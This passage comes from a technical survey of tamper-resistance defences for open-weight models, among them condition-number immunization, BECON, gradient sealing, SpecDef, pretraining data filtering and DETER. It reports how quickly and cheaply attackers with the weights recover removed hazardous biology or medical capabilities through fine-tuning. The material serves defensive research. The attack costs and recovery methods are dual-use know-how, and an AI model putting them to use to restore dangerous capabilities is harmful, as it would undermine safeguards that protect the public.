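Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, built a defence on this bound. They assumed an attacker who freezes the released model's feature extractor, the part that turns inputs into representations, and trains only a linear classifier on top. If the extractor is itself a matrix $\theta$ and the loss is squared error, the Hessian for the classifier is

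$$H = \theta^{\top} K\, \theta$$

where $K$ records how strongly the attacker's data varies in each direction. The developer can't choose $K$ but can choose $\theta$.

Suppose each input consists of two measurements. Their entries in $K$ are 4 and 1 for the harmful data, and 1 and 4 for the data from the model's original task. Both tasks start with a condition number $\kappa$ of 4. If the extractor doubles the first measurement, the first entry of each Hessian becomes four times as large, because $\theta$ appears twice in the formula. The harmful task now has curvatures of 16 and 1, so its $\kappa$ rises to 16. The original task now has curvatures of 4 and 4, so its $\kappa$ falls to 1.

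The trick fails if both kinds of data vary most along the same measurement, because doubling it would then raise $\kappa$ for both. Zheng and colleagues show that no extractor can make one task worse-conditioned and the other better-conditioned if the main directions of the two datasets align perfectly. Vaccine research and weapons research may come close to this case.

Their definition of an immunized model has three parts. The harmful task must be much worse-conditioned with the extractor than on the raw inputs, the original task must be no worse-conditioned, and performance on the original task must stay competitive. The training objective has a term for each:

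$$\min\; \mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}(H_{\text{harm}}) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}(H_{\text{orig}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}$$

$\mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}$ is half the gap between the largest squared singular value and the average one, so it is zero when the curvature is the same in every direction. $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}$ is the reciprocal of half the gap between the average squared singular value and the smallest, so it shrinks as the curvature in the flattest direction falls further below the average. Zheng and colleagues proved that, for linear models, a small enough step on $\mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}$ alone lowers its condition number and one on $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}$ alone raises its condition number, but they did not prove that this holds for steps on all three terms together.

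They first tested the method on house sales, with predicting lot size as the original task and predicting sale price as the "harmful" one. The harmful task's condition number became 19 times as large as on the raw data, and the original task's became 19 times smaller. With only $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}$ in the objective, the harmful task's condition number rose 90-fold, but the original task's also rose 72-fold. They then used handwritten digits, where the original task was to recognize one digit and the harmful task was to recognize another. The full method worked for all 90 pairs, whereas optimizing the two condition numbers directly failed for 32.

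For deeper networks, Zheng and colleagues altered the last layers of two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The harmful task was either identifying models of car or guessing the country where someone took a photograph:

| Network | Harmful task | Harmful task's $\kappa$, relative to original network | ImageNet accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
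| ResNet18 | cars | 2.4 times | 68.2% / 62.4% |
| ResNet18 | countries | 3.3 times | 68.2% / 65.0% |
| ViT | cars | 7.9 times | 81.8% / 82.8% |
| ViT | countries | 20.9 times | 81.8% / 83.2% |

The condition number for ImageNet fell in all four cases. The accuracy gains on ViT, an image transformer, may come from the extra ImageNet training in the objective. ResNet18, an older kind of network, lost up to six points of accuracy, and the harmful task's condition number rose much less than it did on ViT. A classifier trained on the immunized features learned to identify cars more slowly than one trained on features from any of the comparison methods.

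The attacker has few options in these tests. Zheng and colleagues did not test retraining the extractor, which anyone with the weights can do. In the linear case, an invertible extractor loses no information, so the best classifier an attacker could reach is as good as before, and the defence only makes gradient descent take longer to find it.

### BECON adds a plateau

The condition-number method did not work on language models. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, a paper from November 2026, adapted it to the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary tasks with 20% harmful examples mixed in. Between 28% and 39% of its answers to malicious questions were harmful, compared with 24% to 36% for a model that had received only standard refusal training.

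The paper's explanation is that the condition number leaves out the size of the gradient. For a bowl-shaped loss, one step of gradient descent can lower the loss by at most the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1}) \ge \mathcal{L}(\theta_t) - \eta\,\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\|^2$$

A gradient a tenth as long therefore allows at most a hundredth of the improvement per step. If the harmful loss is steep around the released weights, the first few steps can lower it substantially even when $\kappa$ is very large. The researchers derive a lower bound on the harmful loss that remains during an attack, which rises as the condition number grows and as the gradients along the attacker's path shrink.

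Their method, BECON, therefore adds two kinds of term to ordinary refusal training. The plateau term penalizes the fall in harmful loss that would result from one short step, of length $\rho$, in the direction of a harmful fine-tuning step. For a small step, that fall is approximately $\rho\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\|$, so the penalty flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. The term gives the most weight to examples whose loss would change most.

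The condition-number terms need a substitute for the Hessian, which for seven billion weights would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes the gradient $g_k$ of each group. It uses the smallest squared gradient length as a stand-in for $\sigma_{\min}$ and the largest as a stand-in for $\sigma_{\max}$. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}} + \lambda_2 \min_k \|g_k\|^2 - \lambda_3 \max_k \|g_k\|^2$$

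where the $\lambda$ values set the strength of each term. In a check on one small component of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the true condition number did rise during training.

A small gradient can also mean that a model has already learned the harmful task. For a bowl-shaped loss, the harmful loss is at most $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2 / (2\sigma_{\min})$ above its minimum. With a gradient of length 0.01, that limit is 0.00005 when $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1 and 50 when $\sigma_{\min}$ is one millionth. Lowering $\sigma_{\min}$ therefore lets BECON create a plateau far from the harmful solution, and the refusal training keeps the model there. Before any attack, 0.7% of the BECON model's answers to malicious questions were harmful, about the same as after refusal training alone.

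The theory assumes plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at once, but the attackers in the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients. Small gradients alone should therefore slow AdamW less than the theory suggests. The bound also depends on the gradients throughout the attack, but BECON flattens the loss only near the released weights, so an attacker who moves the weights far enough may find large gradients again.

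### How much protection BECON gives

BECON did best on a simulated hosted service, where the company controls how fine-tuning runs. Customers submitted 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful, along with one of three ordinary tasks. After fine-tuning, 2% to 16% of the BECON models' answers were harmful, compared with 15% to 41% for models given standard refusal training. The tests covered three models of seven to nine billion parameters.

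On Llama 2 with mathematics as the ordinary task, the harmful share fell from 24% to 20% with the condition-number terms alone, to 10% with the plateau term alone, and to 4% with the full method. But on the other two tasks, the condition-number terms alone did nearly as well as the full method. It is hard to tell how much of their effect comes from conditioning, because one of them also shrinks gradients directly.

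Attackers who have the weights can train on harmful data alone and for as long as they like. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Llama 2 after such attacks. Booster is an earlier defence with a term much like BECON's plateau term and none for the condition number:

| Passes over the harmful data | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 1.4 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 48.8 | 51.9 |
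| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

After 100 passes, models protected with TAR and RepNoise also gave harmful answers about 55% of the time. The attacker's learning rate mattered as much as the number of passes. Raising it from $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ increased BECON's share of harmful answers from 1% to 34%. The researchers conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it. BECON and Booster also performed similarly across learning rates, so enlarging the condition number seems to add little protection against an attacker who has the weights.

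In one experiment on removed knowledge rather than refusals, the researchers unlearned hazardous biology from Zephyr, a chat model with seven billion parameters, using NPO either alone or with BECON's terms added. Both versions scored 26% on WMDP-Bio, which is close to guessing. After three passes of relearning, the NPO model scored 51% and the BECON version still scored 26%. When the attacker had 60 examples, the scores were 63% and 36%. BECON helped, but 60 examples are very few, and the 36% score suggests that recovery had already begun.

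### What BECON costs

The researchers compared the BECON version of Llama 2 with the unprotected model on general tests and after harmless fine-tuning. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Unprotected model | BECON |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.66 | 45.14 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 38.94 | 42.54 |
| ARC (school science) | 76.30 | 71.74 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 58.96 | 55.26 |
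| SST2 (sentiment), after fine-tuning | 93.90 | 93.50 |
| AGNews (news topics), after fine-tuning | 84.10 | 88.47 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), after fine-tuning | 18.17 | 15.97 |

MMLU hardly moved, while ARC fell by 4.6 points and HellaSwag by 3.7. None of the tests measures near-domain loss.

Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Accuracy rose by more than four points on AGNews but fell by 2.2 points on GSM8K, about an eighth of the unprotected model's score. The refusal training may have caused this drop. In the hosted-service tests, a model with only standard refusal training reached 12.2% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on clean data, which is lower than BECON's score. As with RepNoise, these final scores don't measure how quickly the model learned.

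Training Llama 2 with BECON took 5.7 hours, about twice as long as with TAR or RepNoise, but used less memory. The developer only has to do this training once, before release.

### Closing gates to the gradient

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) shrinks harmful gradients in a different way, by acting on the gates inside a transformer's MLP blocks. Each gate passes its input $u$ through a curve that is almost flat when $u$ is very negative. The gradient that reaches the weights feeding the gate is proportional to the slope of this curve, which is 0.5 at $u=0$ and about −0.0004 at $u=-10$. When $u$ is very negative, these weights therefore receive almost no gradient and hardly change in training.

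The developer trains a disposable copy of the model on sample forbidden material and notes which gates' inputs rise. They then push down the inputs to those gates in the original model whenever it reads such material, while training it to suppress forbidden answers and keep its ordinary abilities.

On Zephyr, this method held the WMDP-Bio score to 34.1% after 125 steps of relearning, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model. RMU did almost as well, at 34.8%. In a second test, the attacker taught models facts about invented authors that the models had never seen. The method gave some protection to most of the models, but it protected the largest, which had nine billion parameters, only when the developer had used the attacker's exact training data.

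After two passes of harmless training on economics texts, the sealed models' prediction error was within 0.005 of the undefended models' error. The sealing was only partial. In the model Li and colleagues examined, the average slope of the chosen gates fell by about 24% on forbidden text and by 11% on ordinary text. They also note that the sealed models started with lower scores on forbidden material and that the gap narrowed during the attack, so the results do not show that these models learn more slowly throughout the attack.

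### SpecDef gives up adaptability

Unlike BECON and gradient sealing, SpecDef is not designed to spare harmless training. It is the defence described earlier that balances a very large multiplication in one layer with a very small one in the next. In the paper that introduced it, Rosati and colleagues considered three ways of slowing gradient descent. The first is to start the attacker in a bad local minimum, where the loss is high but no small step lowers it. Such minima seem to be rare in deep networks, and finding one is computationally intractable. The second is to start the attacker a long way from any good solution, but pretraining has already brought the weights close to good solutions for many tasks. SpecDef therefore relies on the third, which is to change the curvature of the loss.

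The largest stable learning rate is inversely proportional to the sharpest curvature, as in the two-weight example. Rosati and colleagues proved that the Hessian's largest singular value, which measures this curvature, has a lower bound that grows with the largest singular value of a single weight matrix. A developer can therefore raise the curvature by enlarging a few singular values in a few layers, without computing the Hessian.

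The smallest useful learning rate is about $10^{-6}$ for many language models. SpecDef aims to push the largest stable rate below that.

With a multiplier of 10,000, an unlearned Llama model with eight billion parameters collapsed in every run at all five learning rates tested. Three optimizers that account for curvature also failed to overcome the defence. The most successful, Muon, failed consistently once the multiplier reached 100,000.

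A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, because it enlarges the gradients without making the steps unstable. In one test, harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate normally took 293 steps to reach its target score. With a multiplier of 1,000, three runs ended after an average of 33 steps with a mean score above the target, although the model's general predictions became much worse in at least one run. A developer who uses SpecDef therefore has to test the chosen multiplier on the actual model.

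SpecDef is the clearest case of a defence that preserves a model's current performance but not its adaptability. A hospital adapting the model to its own records faces the same obstacle as someone training it on weapons data. SpecDef also enlarges the model by adding layers. Applying it to every layer of a 360-million-parameter model brought the total to 876 million parameters, though the main experiments altered only five layers.

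SpecDef hinders fine-tuning less for the developer than for outside users. Altering ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds, so a company could keep the original weights, fine-tune those and protect each new version before release. SpecDef would suit a model that people are meant to use as published. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future versions might tie the enlarged singular values to particular kinds of data, as condition-number immunization tries to do.

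### A limit on this kind of defence

Rosati and colleagues also proved that a knowledgeable adversary can undo this kind of protection and restore fast training, though doing so requires a linear increase in the size of the model. The theorem covers defences that slow training by raising curvature through the singular values of the weight matrices. Under standard assumptions about the data and the network's other components, developers can raise curvature without limit only through the weight matrices, so a different design of the same type would have the same weakness.

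The researchers also conclude that the same attack works against any defence that aims to lengthen harmful training. This is less certain for BECON and gradient sealing, which rely partly on small gradients instead of high curvature. The researchers expect flattening the loss to be an even weaker defence, because a flat loss lets an attacker take larger steps. BECON's protection drops sharply at higher learning rates, which is consistent with that, although higher rates also help attackers against several other defences.

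The theorem does not cover models that learn a subject slowly because they never had the relevant knowledge. Nor does it cover protections outside the training process, such as hardware that runs only approved software or encryption that restricts how people can use the weights. It also does not cover attackers who train a new model from scratch or train one on the protected model's outputs, and slowing fine-tuning does not prevent them from doing either.

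A linear increase in size adds only modestly to the cost of fine-tuning, and a developer cannot raise that cost much. A multiplier of 10 million required the tenfold increase in size mentioned earlier, but a multiplier of 100,000 already required about a fourfold increase. Making the model ten times larger would raise the cost of the $42 fine-tuning run to about $420, still far below the $10,000 in the sample goal for the security setting.

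## Filtering the pretraining data

The theorem about slowing fine-tuning does not cover models that never had the relevant knowledge. A developer can try to produce such a model by removing text on the dangerous subject from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns features specific to that subject. The model still learns general features from the remaining text, so filtering limits what it knows when training ends, but not its ability to learn the subject later.

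### How a filter decides

A filter gives each document, or each token, a score for how likely it is to concern the unwanted subject, and removes everything that scores above a threshold. The simplest filters count forbidden words. Others use a classifier, usually a small model trained on labelled examples. Two numbers describe how well a filter works:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

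Here $TP$ (true positives) is the number of unwanted documents the filter removes, $FP$ (false positives) is the number of harmless ones it removes, and $FN$ (false negatives) is the number of unwanted ones it misses. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

Documents that the filter wrongly keeps (false negatives) can undo much of the benefit. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 800 million parameters on general text plus small amounts of virology, computer security, nuclear physics and specialised code. In one test, half of the training data had no subject labels, so the filter treated it as harmless. The filtered models then predicted text on the subjects the filter was meant to remove as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training.

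False positives make the model lose harmless knowledge, mostly in neighbouring subjects, which a filter is more likely to confuse with its target. One common way to set the threshold is to maximise the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, as Rathi and Radford (2026) did in most of their experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a developer worried about weapons would presumably accept many false positives to avoid one false negative. When Rathi and Radford lowered the threshold, the trade-off between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest improved for large enough models, though performance on everything else also fell.

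### A language model without weapons-related biology

*Deep Ignorance* trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with a higher proportion of scientific and instructional text.

Their filter had two stages. The first used a list of 6,178 terms that a larger language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, including 92% of the web pages, were kept without further checks. In the second stage, a classifier estimated the probability that each part of a remaining document was hazardous, and the filter removed the document if the estimate for any part exceeded 0.0105, or about 1%.

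On labelled test documents, the word list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%. Its precision on ordinary web pages was probably much lower. The list alone removed 8.4% of the web documents, and adding the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 reduced this to 0.94%. If the classifier was roughly right at that setting, about eight in nine of the documents the list removed were harmless. The list included terms such as "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine", which any immunology text might use.

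The full two-stage filter used 0.83% as much computation as training one model but took nearly a fifth as many chip-hours. It ran on 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,900 chip-hours, compared with about 15,600 for a training run. A developer can reuse the filtered data, but correcting a mistake in the filter means training the model again, which would have cost about $62,000 for a model of this size at $4 a chip-hour.

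The researchers tested hazardous knowledge with two versions of WMDP-Bio, because the original is easy to game. Choosing the longest answer every time scores 46%. For the first version, they dropped the 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. In the second, the model never saw the four options side by side, and its answer was whichever one it found most probable. Guessing gives 25% on both. All figures are percentages:

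| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options not shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list, with classifier added in the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models scored close to chance when the answer options were hidden and about ten points above chance on the multiple-choice version. Those ten points may reflect remaining knowledge or remaining shortcuts. The general averages rise in the last two rows mostly because of one reading test, so they are better evidence that filtering did no harm than that it improved the models.

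*Deep Ignorance* reports no apparent loss outside biology. The researchers also tracked high-school and college biology, as examples of knowledge worth keeping, but excluded virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. The check would therefore miss damage to the legitimate subjects closest to the removed one.

### How long the ignorance lasted

The attackers in this study fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, including papers that experts had used to write the test questions. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The researchers estimate that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues assume that recovering the lost knowledge takes the whole run, which gives the cost of $42 to $50 mentioned earlier.

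The researchers accept that this is not much computation, but suggest that data could be the main obstacle. They note that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. But much of that presumably went to experts who wrote questions, and the papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. Truly dangerous material might still be much harder to collect.

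Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazardous-biology scores unchanged, but it soon undid the effect of circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's representations of hazardous text. The researchers also tried adding false documents about hazardous biology to the training data. At best this slowed relearning slightly, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the documents familiarised them with biological language.

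Filtering seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing behaviour. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of pretraining data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without training on any particular documents.

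### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well. Finding an answer in a passage depends on general reading ability, which filtering does not remove.

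Combining filtering with circuit breaking largely closed this gap, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The researchers note that someone who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. That person might still need the model to explain the passage or combine it with others.

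### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Even with a good classifier, a filter that works on whole documents removes some text it should keep and misses some it should remove. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine from models while keeping biology, using a collection of educational web pages. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. About 77% of all pages contained some medical tokens, so many of the pages it didn't flag contained them too.

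They therefore filtered individual tokens. To get labels, they ran sample text through a nine-billion-parameter model and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into more interpretable features. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity. They trained a much smaller classifier on these labels to label the whole collection.

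The developer can then apply either loss masking or removal to a medical token. With loss masking, the model still reads the token but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Among models that knew equally little medicine, those trained with token filtering were better at biology than those trained with document filtering.

When trained on filtered data, the largest models (1.8 billion parameters) scored near chance on two medical licensing-style exams, slightly below the unfiltered model on biology, and about the same as it on other subjects. With token filtering, their written answers to medical questions were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One filtered model answered that adults get botulism from bullying, peer pressure and social media.

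*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the experiment as a baseline for its own method, which adds suppression to filtering, and found more damage to biology. In models with about a billion parameters, document filtering raised the error in predicting correct exam answers by 1.27 in medicine, 0.44 in biology and 0.03 in general subjects. Token filtering raised it by 3.04, 1.01 and 0.12. Both filters therefore did about a third as much damage to biology as to medicine. This suggests that token filtering has little advantage, although the comparison used only one threshold for each filter at this size.

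Rathi and Radford also examined the models' internal features, and their results fit the distinction between general and specific features. Linear probes could tell medical tokens from non-medical ones almost as well in filtered models as in the unfiltered one. But in a test on small models, probes were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease after token filtering. The filtered models could recognise medical text but lacked the features that separate one branch of medicine from another.

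Removing tokens rather than whole documents helps with safety training. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions and answer others, the models trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Limited evidence suggests that filtering doesn't make a model harder to train on harmless data in general. *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned filtered and unfiltered models on about 99,000 harmless exam questions, and both changed in similar ways. One reading score rose by 7.6 points for the filtered model and 9.7 for the unfiltered one, while MMLU fell by 3.2 and 2.1 points respectively. Someone who wants to teach the filtered model legitimate knowledge of the removed subject does need to train it more, as an attacker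 does.

### Why a large slowdown can be cheap to undo

Rathi and Radford report that token removal slowed their largest model's learning of medicine 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. They then measured how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to bring each model to the unfiltered model's level. The attacker needed only 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, three times as many after loss masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

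The two sets of numbers measure different things. The slowdown is

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

where $C_f$ is the computation spent on pretraining the filtered model, and $C_b$ is the computation at which a model trained on unfiltered text predicts medical text equally well. It describes how little medicine the model picked up from text with the medicine taken out. An attacker doesn't use that text. They train on medical papers, and start with a model that already has the general features.

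A large slowdown can also correspond to a modest difference in performance, because prediction error falls slowly as computation $C$ grows, roughly as $C^{-\alpha}$ with a small exponent $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, a 30-fold slowdown would mean an error about 19% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown about 56% higher ($7{,}000^{0.05} \approx 1.56$). Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew with the square of model size, and a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. By this measure, the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million.

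Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model with a billion parameters matched the unfiltered model on medical papers after fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. The token-filtered model needed 230,000 tokens, which by the arithmetic used earlier would take an H100 about four seconds and cost half a cent.

The model cannot have learned much medicine from those tokens. The unfiltered model was trained on web pages, while the attacker trained and tested on research papers, so some of the improvement probably came from learning how such papers are written. *Deep Ignorance* tested its models on factual questions, and recovery took far longer. Those models were also larger and trained on more text, so the test may not explain the whole difference.

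Training on the answers themselves is even faster. In the short runs by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues described earlier, a filtered model learned its training questions almost as quickly as the unfiltered one, even though it started with fewer biological facts.

### Viral proteins

Proteins offer a cleaner test because public databases already record which ones come from viruses. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the available sequences and some on filtered sets. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the sequences), and the narrowest removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans (0.1%).

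Filtering made the models worse at filling in hidden parts of viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the error on viral proteins by 0.161. The narrowest filter raised it by 0.102, so removing 42 times as many sequences had only 1.6 times the effect. Error on non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008, even with the widest filter, apparently because the models could learn to predict them without viral examples.

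The researchers also tested how well the models could rank mutations by their effects measured in the lab. From the smallest model size to the largest, the rank correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained on unfiltered data, but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, the two kinds of model improved almost equally.

The effects behind these averages differed widely between virus families. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77% of the lost ability to fill in those proteins. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that predictions of mutation effects had got worse. For the influenza family, the correlation fell by just 0.018, so a developer worried about influenza would have gained almost nothing from filtering on this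 test.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every size. The table gives the cost for models trained with the widest filter, at the same chip price as before. The last column converts the results back into tokens, as a share of the 315 billion used in pretraining:

| Parameters | Computation to recover ($10^{18}$ operations) | Cost | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
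| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 | at most 0.04% |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1.00–1.50 | 0.08–0.13% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 0.25–0.42% |

These are the costs for the slowest group to recover, unclassified viruses and phages (viruses that infect bacteria). At 650 million parameters, performance on influenza A and on the general group of human-infecting viruses had recovered by the first check, at a cost of at most $2. Recovery on the pathogens that governments control cost $4 to $6. The $47 to $79 figure therefore probably overstates the protection against the viruses that matter most.

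Some of the lost ability also returned through harmless training. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on mutation experiments with non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The same training improved the unfiltered model too, so a difference remained. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on Wikipedia text did not restore the lost ability, but that text was much less related to the removed subject.

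### Released biology models

Developers already filter the training data of biology models with published weights. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes plants, animals and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its developers found that this made it substantially worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

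*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. The researchers fine-tuned it on viruses from one genus, leaving out one species, then measured how well it predicted that species' sequences. Within 50 steps, it predicted them as well as harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pretraining. This took 0.72 hours on an H100 and cost about $3. An attacker would therefore need sequences from only some of the related species. No unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so the test cannot show whether the model regained everything it lost through filtering.

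Outsiders usually cannot judge the filtering for general language models. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computation the filtering took.

### Do larger models hold out longer?

Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found, over different ranges of model size, that filtering has a stronger effect on larger models before any fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's progress on any subject comes mainly from learning general language patterns, which it can get from other text. A larger model has already learned those patterns, so more of its progress depends on material about the subject itself.

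The studies disagree about how model size affects recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less training, as a share of pretraining, to recover capabilities in medicine, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more for viral proteins.

The studies disagree partly because they set their pretraining budgets differently. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, so recovery can take a smaller share of the pretraining tokens even when it takes more tokens. This happened in Glarou and Jaggi's study, which also used about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter. Between 113 million and 521 million parameters, recovery after token filtering rose from 160,000 to 180,000 tokens, but its share of pretraining fell from 0.007% to 0.002%. Maiwald and colleagues used the same 315 billion tokens at every model size, so in their study the share rises whenever the number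 of recovery tokens does.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because recovery tokens barely changed with size in the medical models but rose at least sixfold between the smallest and largest protein models. The smallest protein models may have had little to recover, because they were too small to learn the viral data well even when trained on it. The subjects also differ. Medical writing shares most of its language with other text, whereas removing some families of viruses had little effect on the model's performance on the rest, which suggests that a model has to learn each family largely from its own sequences.

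The attacks also differed. Rathi and Radford chose the learning rate that worked fastest for each model, while Maiwald and colleagues used one setting for all sizes. If that setting suited the larger models less well, it would have exaggerated the trend. The evidence for the trend is also weakest for the largest model, whose range of 0.25% to 0.42% includes the whole range for the 650-million-parameter model.

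For a developer, the absolute amount of computation needed to undo filtering matters more than the share, and it rises with model size in both settings because larger models use more computation per token. In Glarou and Jaggi's medical models, the computation needed to undo document filtering grew about sevenfold between 113 million parameters and one billion, but still cost less than a cent. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Casper and colleagues list as unresolved whether a model can acquire dangerous capabilities from entirely innocuous data.

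## Suppressing or isolating a capability during training, and rebuilding by distillation

Filtering removes many documents about a subject from the training data. The developer can use these documents to train the model to be bad at the subject while it learns everything else, or can let the model learn the subject only in parts of the network that the developer later deletes. If the model is already finished, the developer can make it unlearn the capability and then train a new or damaged network to copy its outputs, which that network can usually do without learning the capability.

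### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi combined document filtering with gradient ascent in a method they call DETER. The developer pretrains the model on filtered text as usual. After every 50 steps, they take one step that raises the model's error on a forget set of removed documents. In its simplest form, this step changes the weights $\theta$ as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

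Here $\eta$ is the current learning rate, and $c$, usually 3 or 5, makes the suppression step larger than an ordinary training step. The ordinary steps between suppression steps protect general knowledge, so DETER needs no separate retain loss.

Glarou and Jaggi targeted medicine. They used a classifier to rank documents by how medical they were, then filtered out the top-ranked ones, up to 20% of all tokens. This caught 99% of medical documents, though more than half of the removed documents were not medical. For the forget set they used only the highest-ranked quarter of the removed text. About 94% of those documents were medical, but they included only half of all the medical documents. A narrow forget set makes sense because the model trains against everything in it, so a harmless document does more damage there than if the filter only removes it.

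The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make each model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model does:

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
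| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

At the largest size, recovery took 2.09 million tokens instead of 0.10 million. That is roughly 20 times as many, but still only 0.010% of the number of tokens used to pretrain the model. By the earlier calculation, an H100 would process them in about 38 seconds, for four cents. The ratio grows quickly with model size, but Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so some of the trend could be chance.

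Timing seems to account for most of the benefit. With gradient ascent applied to the same documents after pretraining, and a penalty for changing the model's other predictions, the 521-million-parameter model needed only about 6% more tokens to recover than it did with filtering alone. On the smallest model, gradient ascent worked better than six other, less crude suppression losses, such as one that pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability.

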